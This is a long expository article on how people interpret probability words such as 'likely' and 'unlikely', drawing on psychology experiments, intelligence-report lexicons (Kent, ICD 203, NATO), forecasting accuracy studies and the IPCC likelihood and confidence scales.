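| Cost (£ million) | Probability in the chart | Called it "likely" | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 17.3% | 24.0% | 30.6% |
| 90–120 | 42.1% | 94.8% | 56.5% |
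| 100–110 | 15.0% | 87.5% | 55.0% |
| Over 130 | 18.0% | 28.1% | 36.7% |

Most people called the narrow range in the middle "likely" and the ranges at either end "not likely", although both ends were slightly more probable. No participant called all four ranges "not likely", which would have been the correct answer if "likely" meant "more than 50%".

People seem to choose a "likely" amount because it is typical, then give it the probability that "likely" would suggest for a yes-or-no event. Misreading the chart doesn't seem to be the main cause. In another study, researchers printed the percentage above each bar and asked for the range of "likely" costs. Of the 43 people who chose only the narrow middle range, ten gave its probability as 15–16%, while most put it above 50%. In a study about exam results, people who answered every question about the chart correctly used "likely" just as often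 as those who made mistakes.

The sea-level experiment found a similar mismatch for "unlikely". Readers took the word to mean a probability of 24%, yet most used it for a rise that none of the 200 models projected.

Besides typicality, people's expectations may affect which outcomes they call "probable". Teigen and colleagues gave 72 Norwegian students wider cost ranges at the two ends, each with a probability of about 29%. In this version, 72% of the students called the highest range "probable", and 75% said the same of the middle range. The researchers suggest that people expect large public projects to go over budget.

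Readers may prepare only for the "likely" amount. A council told that a road is "likely" to cost £100–110 million may not set aside money for a cost above £130 million, even though the higher cost is more probable. A forecast that 5 mm of rain is "likely" may also mean only that 5 mm is a typical amount, and a word-to-number table based on yes-or-no events can't give the probability of that amount.

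### Implied advice

Directionality also affects what readers think they should do. In 1999, Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun described a patient considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all participants would have advised the patient to try it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third would have when it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. People took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%.

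Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota measured the effect on decisions in a computer game. Their 55 participants played landslide experts who read a forecast, decided whether to evacuate an area and then learned whether a landslide had happened. Some forecasts used negative phrases such as "unlikely", and others used positive ones such as "a small probability". Before the game, participants gave the two sets similar probabilities. A correct evacuation earned 20 points and a needless one cost 5, while staying earned nothing if there was no landslide and cost 50 if there was. If p is the probability of a landslide, the expected points are

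evacuate: 20p − 5(1 − p) = 25p − 5

stay: −50p

Evacuating is better when 25p − 5 is greater than −50p, that is, when p is above about 6.7%. Participants should therefore have evacuated for many landslides that were "unlikely". With negative phrases, they failed to evacuate before a landslide in 11% of decisions and evacuated needlessly in 17%. With positive phrases, the figures were 6% and 31%. Participants made more mistakes in total with positive phrases but scored more points, because missed evacuations lost so many points.

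This result depends on how the points were assigned. If participants had lost 70 points for a needless evacuation, evacuating would have been worthwhile only at probabilities above 50%, and the positive phrases would probably have lowered scores. The right decision depends on the consequences of each mistake as well as the probability, and a forecaster often doesn't know what those consequences would be for the reader.

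*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) argues for separating forecasts from advice. In two experiments with 859 participants in total, some participants read a financial advisor's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it had about a 20% chance of doing so (25% in the second experiment). Others read "likely" or a high percentage. All of them then learned that they had acted on the forecast, investing if it was high and not investing if it was low, and how the stock had performed.

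After a low forecast, participants considered an advisor who had said "unlikely" less credible than one who had given a percentage if the stock rose, and more credible if it fell. After a high forecast, using a word or a number made no difference. Collins and Mandel propose that people hear "unlikely" as advice not to buy and judge the advisor by how that advice turns out. A low percentage is less clear as advice, so the advisor gets less blame and less credit. "Likely" and a high percentage both suggest buying, so people judge advisors who use them similarly.

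When the stock rose, the advisor who said "unlikely" lost more credibility than the one who said 25%. Participants in the second experiment took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average, but this mismatch doesn't explain the result, because an advisor understood to mean 48% should lose less credibility than one who said 25%.

Participants in the second experiment also rated how clearly the forecast conveyed a probability and a recommendation. For low forecasts, those who read the word found the recommendation clearer than the probability, and those who read the number found the probability clearer. It is harder to tell whether words or numbers gave the clearer recommendation, because one sentence in the results reports that numbers did, while the discussion reports that words did.

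Collins and Mandel apply these findings to intelligence analysts and other experts who are supposed to inform decisions without steering them. Advice implied by a word is hard to challenge, because the analyst can deny having given any. It may also sway policymakers towards the analyst's preferences, or tempt analysts to choose words that suit what policymakers already want. Collins and Mandel therefore recommend giving the forecast as a number and any advice separately, with reasons. In the landslide game, an analyst might write, "There is a 10% chance of a landslide. We recommend evacuating, because a missed evacuation costs ten times as much as a needless one." A reader with different costs could then accept the forecast but reject the advice.

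Numbers also direct readers' attention. In the IPCC experiment, 79% of readers said that "a 10–33% probability" drew attention to warming reaching 3 °C. A reviewer of Collins and Mandel's paper objected that the word "chance" might itself be positive and so explain part of the effect of "a 20% chance". Collins and Mandel disagree and propose testing "an unlikely chance", which should sound less negative than "unlikely" if the reviewer is right. The evidence so far suggests that numbers imply weaker advice than negative phrases, which still supports using numbers for forecasts. Collins and Mandel accept that implied advice can be useful when a message is meant to influence behaviour.

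### Uncertainty in the speaker and in the world

"I am not sure" attributes the uncertainty to the speaker, who may lack information that someone else has, while "It is uncertain" attributes it to the world, as if nobody could know. Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, asked 131 students in Norway which wording sounded more natural for different statements. On average, 88% chose "I am" for facts that anyone could look up, such as whether Lithuania is south of Latvia. The share fell to 64% for future events and 37% for questions that may never have an answer, such as whether Robin Hood really lived.

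Listeners notice the difference too. In another of the study's experiments, 256 French speakers read football predictions that began with either "I am" or "It is", followed by phrases such as "almost certain". The pronoun did not change the probability they inferred, but they considered the "It is" predictions more informative and more likely to be based on statistics. In an experiment with 81 students that varied the speaker's expertise, an expert seemed more knowledgeable when using "I am", and a novice when using "It is". One explanation is that people value an expert's personal judgment but want a novice to rely on outside evidence. However, the sample was small, and everyone read about the same fictional football fan. Researchers have since compared the two kinds of hedge in a chatbot's answers.

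Psychologists disagree about what the pronoun conveys. Some argue that "I" marks a statement as subjective and "it" as objective. The Norwegian answers don't fit this view well, because the students preferred "it" most strongly for Robin Hood, about whom there is little objective evidence.

Saying that a statement is certain can weaken it. In *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, Teigen and Juanchich (2024) describe two men in a pub. One says that a town is 50 miles away, and the other says he is "certain" that another town is 50 miles away. Asked who seemed more confident, 58% of participants chose the man who did not mention certainty. People rarely say they are certain of something unless there is some doubt about it, so the word can suggest doubt. It can also change how people interpret a number. Most people took "200 lives will be saved", out of 600 at risk, to mean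 exactly 200, but saying it was "certain" that 200 would be saved suggested at least 200.

### Why equal averages are not enough

The Brier score, applied to readers' numbers, would barely distinguish "unlikely" from "a small possibility". If the true chance is 20%, the readings in experiment 2 give an average excess penalty of about 0.031 for "unlikely" and 0.022 for "a small possibility". The score does not measure the difference in the reasons readers gave, which were against the event for 97% of readers after "unlikely" but only 20% after "a small possibility".

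If an editor or a language model swaps the two phrases because a table gives both about 20%, the swap could therefore change what readers do while leaving their numbers almost unchanged. It may be harmless for some purposes, since the wording had no significant effect on readers' concern in the IPCC experiment. To find out whether it is, researchers have to compare the decisions readers make with each phrase, as in the landslide game. They also have to use the same kind of event, because a number measured for "likely" rain does not apply to a "likely" amount of rain.

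## Standard probability terms in intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies write forecasts for many readers and can't adapt each phrase to every reader's vocabulary, so they have tried to fix the meanings in advance with a *lexicon*, a list that assigns a number or range to each probability word. A lexicon works only if both analysts and readers use its definitions, and most of the problems have come from readers not doing so.

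### A "serious possibility" in 1951

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior officials, on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Its key judgment was that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw these estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the board had in mind. Kent's own figure, 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, jolted the chairman, whose staff had understood the odds to be much lower.

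Kent then asked the other board members what probability they had in mind when they agreed on the phrase. Their figures all differed, ranging from about 20% to about 80%. Since this was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, Kent wondered whether the earlier ones had the same problem.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to match phrases to odds. They began with 11 phrases but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. They started again, this time with the numbers, and defined five levels between impossibility and certainty. The last column of the table below adds the range that each margin implies.

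| Kent's phrase | Probability | Give or take | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5% | 2–12% |

The table has a gap and an inconsistency. It has no phrase for a 15% chance. "Probable" is centred on 75%, so its opposite should be centred on 25%, but the table centres "probably not" on 30%. Kent lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", yet elsewhere in the essay he says that "unlikely" means about one chance in four.

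Kent left "possible" out of the table. He wanted analysts to use it only for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never with an adjective, as in "serious possibility". He also noticed what psychologists now call directionality. He warned in a footnote that if an analyst believes something important has a 30% chance of happening, "improbable" will probably sound more negative than the analyst intends, and that avoiding this takes a few more words.

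Kent's table never became official. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", complained that he was trying to give language "a bogus precision". They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning however carefully the analyst chose the word. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He gave up on printing the table in every estimate, and an introductory note on the CIA's copy of his essay says that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

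Vague phrases continued to cause trouble. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable (retold in Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

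Analysts also did not settle on a few standard words. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted 50 words in the key judgments of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. "Will" was by far the most common, with over 700 uses. Some of these may have been part of phrases such as "will probably", but "will" on its own expresses no uncertainty.

### The US, UK and NATO lists

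The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) now requires US analysts to use a standard list of probability terms. Its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, sets out seven probability ranges and two sets of terms for them. For example, an analyst can write "likely" or "probable" for 55–80%. ODNI strongly discourages mixing the two sets, and a report that does so must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. Analysts also may not state an event's likelihood and their "confidence level" in the same sentence.

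The UK government's list is called the Probability Yardstick. The NATO list below is from the alliance's 2016 intelligence doctrine, as reproduced in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

| United States | United Kingdom | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to about 5% | Highly unlikely: under 10% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | |
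| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% or more | Highly likely: over 90% |

"Unlikely" covers 10 percentage points in the British list, 25 in the American one and 30 in NATO's. The British and NATO ranges for "highly likely" do not overlap. An 85% chance is "very likely" to an American analyst, "highly likely" to a British one and "likely" under the NATO standard. Britain and the United States both belong to NATO, so an official may receive reports that follow different lists, and a reader who has learned one list will misread reports that use another.

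Kent would have rejected "realistic possibility" because it adds an adjective to "possibility". Participants in Kucharski's quiz put the phrase at 57% on average, above the top of the British range. A government can define such a phrase for its own analysts, but other readers will still give it its ordinary meaning unless something prompts them to check the definition.

### Guides that readers don't open

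Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, compared ways of giving readers the US definitions. They showed 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, eight statements from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the official table, and a third could hold the mouse over the word to see its range in a tooltip. The fourth saw the *combined format*, with the range beside the word, as in "likely (55–80%)". For each statement, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the authors had in mind.

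The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one:

overlap = (width shared by both ranges) / (distance from the lowest to the highest endpoint of the two)

Suppose someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, while the official range is 5–20%. The ranges share the 10 points from 5% to 15%, and together they span the 19 points from 1% to 20%, so the overlap score is 10/19, or 53%. The score is negative when the ranges don't overlap.

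This formula penalizes precise answers. Someone who reads "likely" as 60–75% stays inside the official 55–80% but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, therefore re-analysed the data using the share of each participant's range that lay inside the official one, which gives this person 100%. The last column below shows the *consistency rate*, the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range.

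| Format | Overlap, original | Overlap, re-analysed | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Combined format | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The choice of measure affects how poorly the words seem to perform, but it doesn't change the ranking of the formats. The table and the tooltip helped a little, and the printed range helped much more.

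The main reason seems to be that most people did not use the link or the tooltip. Only 47% of those with a link ever clicked on it, and they did so for an average of two of the eight statements. In the tooltip group, 46% said they had used the feature, for an average of 4.5 statements.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose that seeing the range for a statement raises overlap on that statement from 32% to 66% and has no effect on the others. Overlap should then average about 51% for people who look at the range for 4.5 of the eight statements, and about 41% for people who look at it for two. Among people who used the guides, the actual overlap was 49% with the tooltip and 44% with the table. By this estimate, the definitions worked about as well in a tooltip or table as in brackets, once somebody read them. The calculation ignores differences between people who look things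 up and people who don't, as well as the possibility that someone who opened the table once remembered it for later statements.

Readers probably use such guides less outside experiments, because a minister with a long report to read has less reason to click than these participants, who had volunteered for research. The instructions also pointed out the tooltip, because only four of the 12 people who had it in a pilot study noticed it.

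Participants who saw the combined format could copy the range beside the word, so the result is less impressive than it first appears. Even so, 18% of best estimates fell outside that range. The experiment also can't show whether readers who have the correct number in mind would make better decisions.

In this sample, readers who were not given the definitions placed the strongest terms closer to 50% than the official ranges do, but not "likely" and "unlikely". When the words appeared without a context, people's readings of "almost no chance" and "almost certainly" were less extreme than the US ranges. In the statements, their average for "likely" was 73%, above the official midpoint of 67.5%, and their average for "unlikely" was 29%, below the midpoint of 32.5%. Best estimates varied more for the two negative terms than for the two positive ones, with standard deviations of about 21 and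 13 percentage points respectively.

### Words, numbers or both

The word may not be necessary if a number beside it solves most of the problem. In their NATO study, Mandel and Irwin tested the range by itself, a format that earlier experiments on such lists had left out. They analysed answers from 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada. Participants saw the NATO list, then read about a crisis involving 1,000 displaced civilians. Each person judged one analyst forecast, either that half of the civilians would survive or that half would die. Depending on the group, the forecast expressed the probability with a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), the word and its range, or only the range, such as "a 60%–90% chance".

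| Format | Consistency rate | Answered exactly 50% | Answered 49–51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 23.3% | 37.2% |
| Combined format | 69% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| Range only | 69% | 2.6% | 5.8% |

In the word-only group, the median reading was at or near 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though people had read definitions of these words moments earlier. The definitions seem to have had little effect. Half of the group saw the NATO list with the terms in order but without the percentages, and their best estimates did not differ significantly from those of the other half. People who chose to look at the list again just before answering did better, but not as well as those who had the range in the sentence itself.

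The combined format and the range alone performed about equally well on all three of the study's measures of agreement. Agreement was much worse with the word alone.

#### The fifty-fifty responders

More than a third of the word-only group answered within a point of 50%, and they had to move the slider there because it started at 0. Without these people, the medians for both words fell inside the NATO ranges, so the median of 50% for "likely" may not mean that typical readers think the word is weak.

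Many of them may have meant "I don't know" rather than an even chance. Their other answers offer some support for this. About 11% of the word-only group gave 50%, or close to it, as their lowest, best and highest estimates, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Someone who thinks "likely" is a vague word near the middle of the scale would probably give a wide range. Answering 50% with no range looks more like a refusal to turn the word into a number. Mandel and Irwin suggest that these people may be unable to do so, although they scored no worse than others on a test of numeracy.

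These responders can make an average look regressive even if everyone else reads the word correctly. If a share f of readers answers 50% and the rest average m, the overall mean is

mean reading = f · 50% + (1 − f) · m

If 37% of readers answer 50% whatever the word is, and the rest read it as 70%, the mean is about 63%, even though nobody read the word as 63%. A writer could compensate with a stronger word if all readers shifted the original one towards the middle. But in this example a stronger word wouldn't help the readers who always answer 50%, and it would mislead those who had understood the weaker one. Experiments that report only mean readings, including some on climate reports, don't distinguish these cases. They need to report how many people answered 50%.

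Fifty-fifty responders do not account for all of the regression toward 50% in this study. After Mandel and Irwin removed them, readings in the word-only group still averaged only 12 points from 50% in the correct direction, compared with 17 points for the range alone. The combined format averaged 16 points and did not differ significantly from either.

There is also reason to doubt that a third of readers usually respond this way. Every forecast in the study said that "half" of the civilians would survive or die. Some participants may have answered 50% because they confused that share with the probability, an easier mistake to make when the sentence contained no other figure. In Kucharski's quiz, where the phrases stood alone, at most one in ten answers for "likely" was below 60%. The forecasts also concerned an amount, and people often call an amount "likely" when it is merely typical. Repeating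 the experiment with a yes-or-no event would show how much of the effect comes from the scenario.

### Analysts who recorded numbers

Analysts who use a lexicon must decide how probable something is before they choose a word, and one Canadian intelligence unit had its analysts write down the number too. From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes promoted the use of scores out of ten beside the verbal terms, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues' summary of his account, the analysts resisted at first, especially the use of percentages, because numbers might suggest that somebody had calculated them. They got used to the practice in time, and Barnes reported that it drew more attention to the judgments and made their uncertainty more transparent.

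The numbers also made it possible to check the forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 of the unit's analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the unit determined what had happened in each case. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

The forecasts were very good. In 94% of cases the analysts had put the event on the correct side of 50%. The AUROC was 0.94. The Brier score breaks down as

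0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (miscalibration) = 0.074

Someone who knew only how often the events happened overall, and gave that figure every time, would have scored 0.240.

The remaining miscalibration was mostly underconfidence. Events that the analysts considered probable happened more often than they forecast, and improbable ones happened less often. The gap between forecast and frequency was about 13 percentage points, and moving the forecasts to more extreme points on the same scale, such as from 7.5/10 to 9/10, reduced it to about 5. Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies not to copy this correction without studying their own forecasts. Changing 9/10 to 10/10, which is part of the correction, would be risky even for the Canadian unit because it presents a strong forecast as a certainty.

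Analysts' underconfidence and readers' regressive interpretation both push estimates toward 50%. If an analyst writes "7.5/10" for events that happen 90% of the time, and a reader takes the accompanying word to mean 65%, the reader's estimate is 25 points too low. Seeing the number could have corrected only the reader's part of this error, but the unit included numbers only in internal versions of its reports, not in the finished ones. The trial therefore shows that analysts can produce good numerical forecasts, but not how policymakers respond to them.

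The high accuracy depends somewhat on which forecasts could be scored. The outcome was ambiguous in about 20% of the forecasts with numbers. Separately, 16% of all unconditional forecasts had no number and so could not be scored, because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might" that the unit considered too imprecise to translate. When Mandel and Barnes counted the ambiguous outcomes as partial or unknown, the Brier score rose to 0.090. When they instead included the forecasts without numbers and treated each as 50%, it rose to 0.097. Accuracy was still high in both cases.

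A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted 2,013 forecasts from words into numbers and again found them very well calibrated but underconfident. An agency can thus score verbal forecasts after the fact if its analysts used the words consistently enough for the conversion to make sense.

### The accuracy lost by rounding

A forecaster who has a number in mind but reports one of seven words loses some information. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 numerical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of its category, as if a reader had seen only the word and known exactly which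 range it stood for, and calculated how much this worsened the Brier score.

They tried four sets of categories. The first was the current US list, and the second divided the scale into seven equal parts. The third had three parts, for statements of "low", "moderate" or "high" confidence, which analysts often use as if they were probabilities. The last had two, for phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The table shows the median increase in the Brier score.

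| Forecasters | US list | Seven equal parts | Three parts | Two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants each year. Their average loss with two categories was 562%, partly because their errors were so small to begin with. A forecast of 1% for an event that does not happen scores 0.0001, and rounding it to 25%, the middle of the lower half, raises the score to 0.0625, which is 625 times as high. A few such cases can dominate an average of percentages, so the medians are a better guide.

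Rounding forecasts to seven equal parts of the scale reduced the superforecasters' accuracy more than rounding them to the US list did, probably because the US list has narrow categories at both ends. About 19% of all forecasts in the tournament were exactly 0% or 100%. Seven equal parts move a forecast of 1% to about 7%, while the US list moves it to 3%. The study did not test NATO's five terms, but their lowest category runs up to 10%, so rounding to it would presumably reduce accuracy more than rounding to the lowest US category.

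The tournament differed from intelligence work in that its forecasters were volunteers who made their predictions, on average, 76 days before the question closed. The results are therefore weak evidence about forecasts for several years ahead. Also, nobody in the study wrote or read a verbal forecast, so the losses come entirely from rounding and don't include any from misreading.

### The objection that numbers give false precision

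Critics of numerical forecasts often argue that they look more exact than the evidence allows. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 7-in-10 chance from a 6-in-10 chance, other than greater conviction. In computer security, a policy expert quoted in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (Kantor, Egan and colleagues, 2017) also saw a "false sense of precision" in ratings based on one analyst's opinion, but wanted agreed terms and methods. Almost everyone in that study thought a standard scale for confidence would help.

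The objection contains a claim about forecasters and another about readers. On the first, Friedman and colleagues found that rounding to the US list made forecasts worse in every group they examined, including people with no training, so the detail in the numbers contained some real information. If forecasters couldn't tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance, rounding would remove only noise and shouldn't make their forecasts worse. It might even improve the forecasts of overconfident people by making them less extreme.

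But for most forecasters, a list of seven well-chosen ranges preserved about 99% of the accuracy. Lowenthal's two chances both fall within "likely" on the US list. If every reader understood the words as intended, there would be little reason to use exact numbers except for the best forecasters. There would still be strong reasons to avoid "we assess" and other two-way distinctions.

Misreading the words appears to add more error than rounding probabilities to categories does. The two can be roughly compared using the excess Brier penalty, (q − p)². If true probabilities are spread evenly over a category of width w and the reader always assumes the middle, the average penalty is w²/12. The US range for "likely" is 25 points wide, so its penalty is 0.25²/12, or about 0.005. In Kucharski's quiz, readings of "likely" had a variance of about 0.011, and their mean was five points above the middle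 of the US range, which adds another 0.003. The penalty from misreading is thus about 0.013, or two and a half times the penalty from rounding. Stating the range removes most of the misreading penalty, and stating a number can remove both.

One claim is that readers will mistake a numerical judgment for a measurement. Neither the tournament nor the Canadian trial tested this, since no policymaker saw the numbers. Giving a range partly addresses the concern, because a range looks less exact than a single figure. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, ranges worked as well alone as they did with a probability word.

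Readers may also misread the range in "likely (55–80%)" as the analyst's uncertainty about this particular event, when it only defines the word "likely". An analyst who believes the chance is between 65% and 70% would have to print the same range as one who can't narrow it any further. If the analyst has a more specific estimate, "likely (65–70%)" gives the reader more information and still follows the US list.

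## The likelihood scale in climate reports

Climate scientists also write for readers who may never look up a definition. The IPCC, a United Nations body, has its authors choose probability words from a *likelihood scale*. The ranges on this scale overlap, unlike those in the intelligence lists. IPCC authors also rate the evidence for many findings on a second scale, using phrases such as "high confidence". Even some of these authors treat the two scales as interchangeable.

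### Overlapping ranges

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current scale. The scale has seven main terms. The table also includes "extremely likely", "more likely than not" and "extremely unlikely", which IPCC authors may add where appropriate.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
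| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | over 50% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

"Likely" covers every probability from 66% to 100%, so it includes the whole range of "very likely", which starts at 90%. A 97% chance therefore fits four of the scale's terms, from "more likely than not" to "extremely likely". On the US intelligence list, it fits only the top category.

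Nested ranges let authors state a minimum without implying a maximum. For example, the evidence might show that a region has at least a 70% chance of becoming drier, but not whether the chance is 75% or 98%. "Likely" is accurate here if it means 66–100%. If it meant 66–90%, the authors would be ruling out 98% without evidence.

Readers may take "likely" to exclude the probabilities that "very likely" covers, because people normally assume that a speaker who could have said "very likely" would have done so. They will often be right, since Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, suspected that most people would find the nested ranges confusing, but had no data on this. Nesting may also make readers look more accurate than they are, because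 someone who takes "likely" to mean 67% is inside the official range even if the report's authors meant 95%.

When report authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give a numerical range, such as 90–95%, without any of the terms in the table.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. *Confidence*, as the IPCC uses the term, is a judgment of how well the evidence supports a finding. Report authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". The previous guidance assigned numbers to these levels, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the numbers and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability.

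Suppose ten good studies agree that one region has a 70% chance of becoming drier, while a single rough model gives the same figure for another region. The likelihood is the same, but confidence is much higher for the first region, and new research is more likely to change the figure for the second. Because a likelihood doesn't show how strong the evidence is, authors are not allowed to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know. They should instead describe the evidence and the level of agreement. Readers who answer "50%" to mean "I don't know" confuse an even chance with a lack of knowledge.

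IPCC authors can combine likelihood and confidence in one sentence, which ICD 203 forbids US intelligence analysts to do. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) quotes a finding that the average global temperature for 2016–2035 was "very unlikely" to be more than 1.5 °C above its 1850–1900 level, followed by "medium confidence". IPCC authors can leave out the confidence level if it is high or very high. Few readers outside the IPCC would guess that "likely" without a confidence level therefore implies at least high confidence.

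A reader who has to act on such a finding needs one probability. Suppose climate models give an event a 95% chance, there is an 80% chance that the models are sound, and the event has an even chance if they are not. The overall probability is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

If a reader lowers the models' 95% to allow for flaws in the models, the overall probability can fall below 90%, even though the models' result is "very likely". But if the authors had already allowed for those flaws when they arrived at 95%, the reader would be counting the same doubt twice. The wording doesn't show whether they had. According to interviews that Kause and colleagues cite, some IPCC authors treat likelihood and confidence as interchangeable, while others treat confidence as a separate judgment about the quality of the likelihood estimate.

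In 2018, Kause and colleagues surveyed authors from the IPCC's sixth assessment. The researchers asked for the numerical range that best represented "likely" and "very unlikely", each with high and with medium confidence, and counted how many answers lay entirely inside the official range.

| Wording | Experts' ranges inside the official one |
|---|---|
| "Likely", high confidence | 50% |
| "Likely", medium confidence | 18% |
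| "Very unlikely", high confidence | 42% |
| "Very unlikely", medium confidence | 20% |

With medium confidence, the experts' ranges were about three percentage points wider, and both ends were closer to 50%. Under the guidance this is a mistake, because "likely" has the same range at every confidence level. But an expert who combined likelihood and confidence, as in the calculation above, would give this kind of answer. The measure is also strict, since a range of 60–90% for "likely" counted as wrong. Even so, the experts had written IPCC reports, and at least half of their ranges were wrong by this measure when confidence was high.

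There is less evidence about the public, although Kause and colleagues cite research suggesting that a stated confidence level can change how probable people think an event is.

### Reading the IPCC's sentences

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how members of the public interpret the likelihood terms. Their participants were 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and, for each sentence, gave lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability its authors had in mind. The researchers had reworded four sentences so that "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" each appeared in three, and the remaining sentence used "more likely than not".

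A control group saw only the sentences. A translation group also saw the IPCC's table and could reopen it at any time. Two other groups saw the combined format, one with the IPCC's ranges and one with narrower ranges inside them. The table below merges the control group with the translation group, and the two combined-format groups with each other. "Width" is the median distance between a reader's lowest and highest values.

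| Term | IPCC range | Median, no numbers in sentence | Median, combined format | Width, no numbers | Width, combined format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% | 26 points | 16 points |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% | 30 points | 23 points |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% | 29 points | 21 points |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% | 23 points | 16 points |

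When the sentences contained no numbers, participants interpreted the probability phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC defined them. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Budescu and colleagues found it hard to believe that the IPCC meant such low probabilities when it wrote that recent Northern Hemisphere temperatures were "very likely" the highest in 500 years.

The official table made only a small difference. For the four main terms, 14% of the translation group's ranges lay entirely inside the IPCC's, compared with 6% of the control group's. The combined format helped more. It reduced the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41% and moved the medians away from 50% for all four terms, though not significantly for "likely". The improvement was greatest for "very unlikely". If the true chance is 5%, a reading of 33% adds 0.078 to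 the expected Brier score, compared with 0.014 for a reading of 17%.

An error rate of 41% is high when the range is beside the word. Wintle and colleagues' readers missed the US ranges only 18% of the time in that format. The scoring probably explains some of the difference. Budescu and colleagues averaged each person's answers for a term before checking them, so one low answer for "very likely" could pull an average below 90%. The IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are also narrower than the US ranges.

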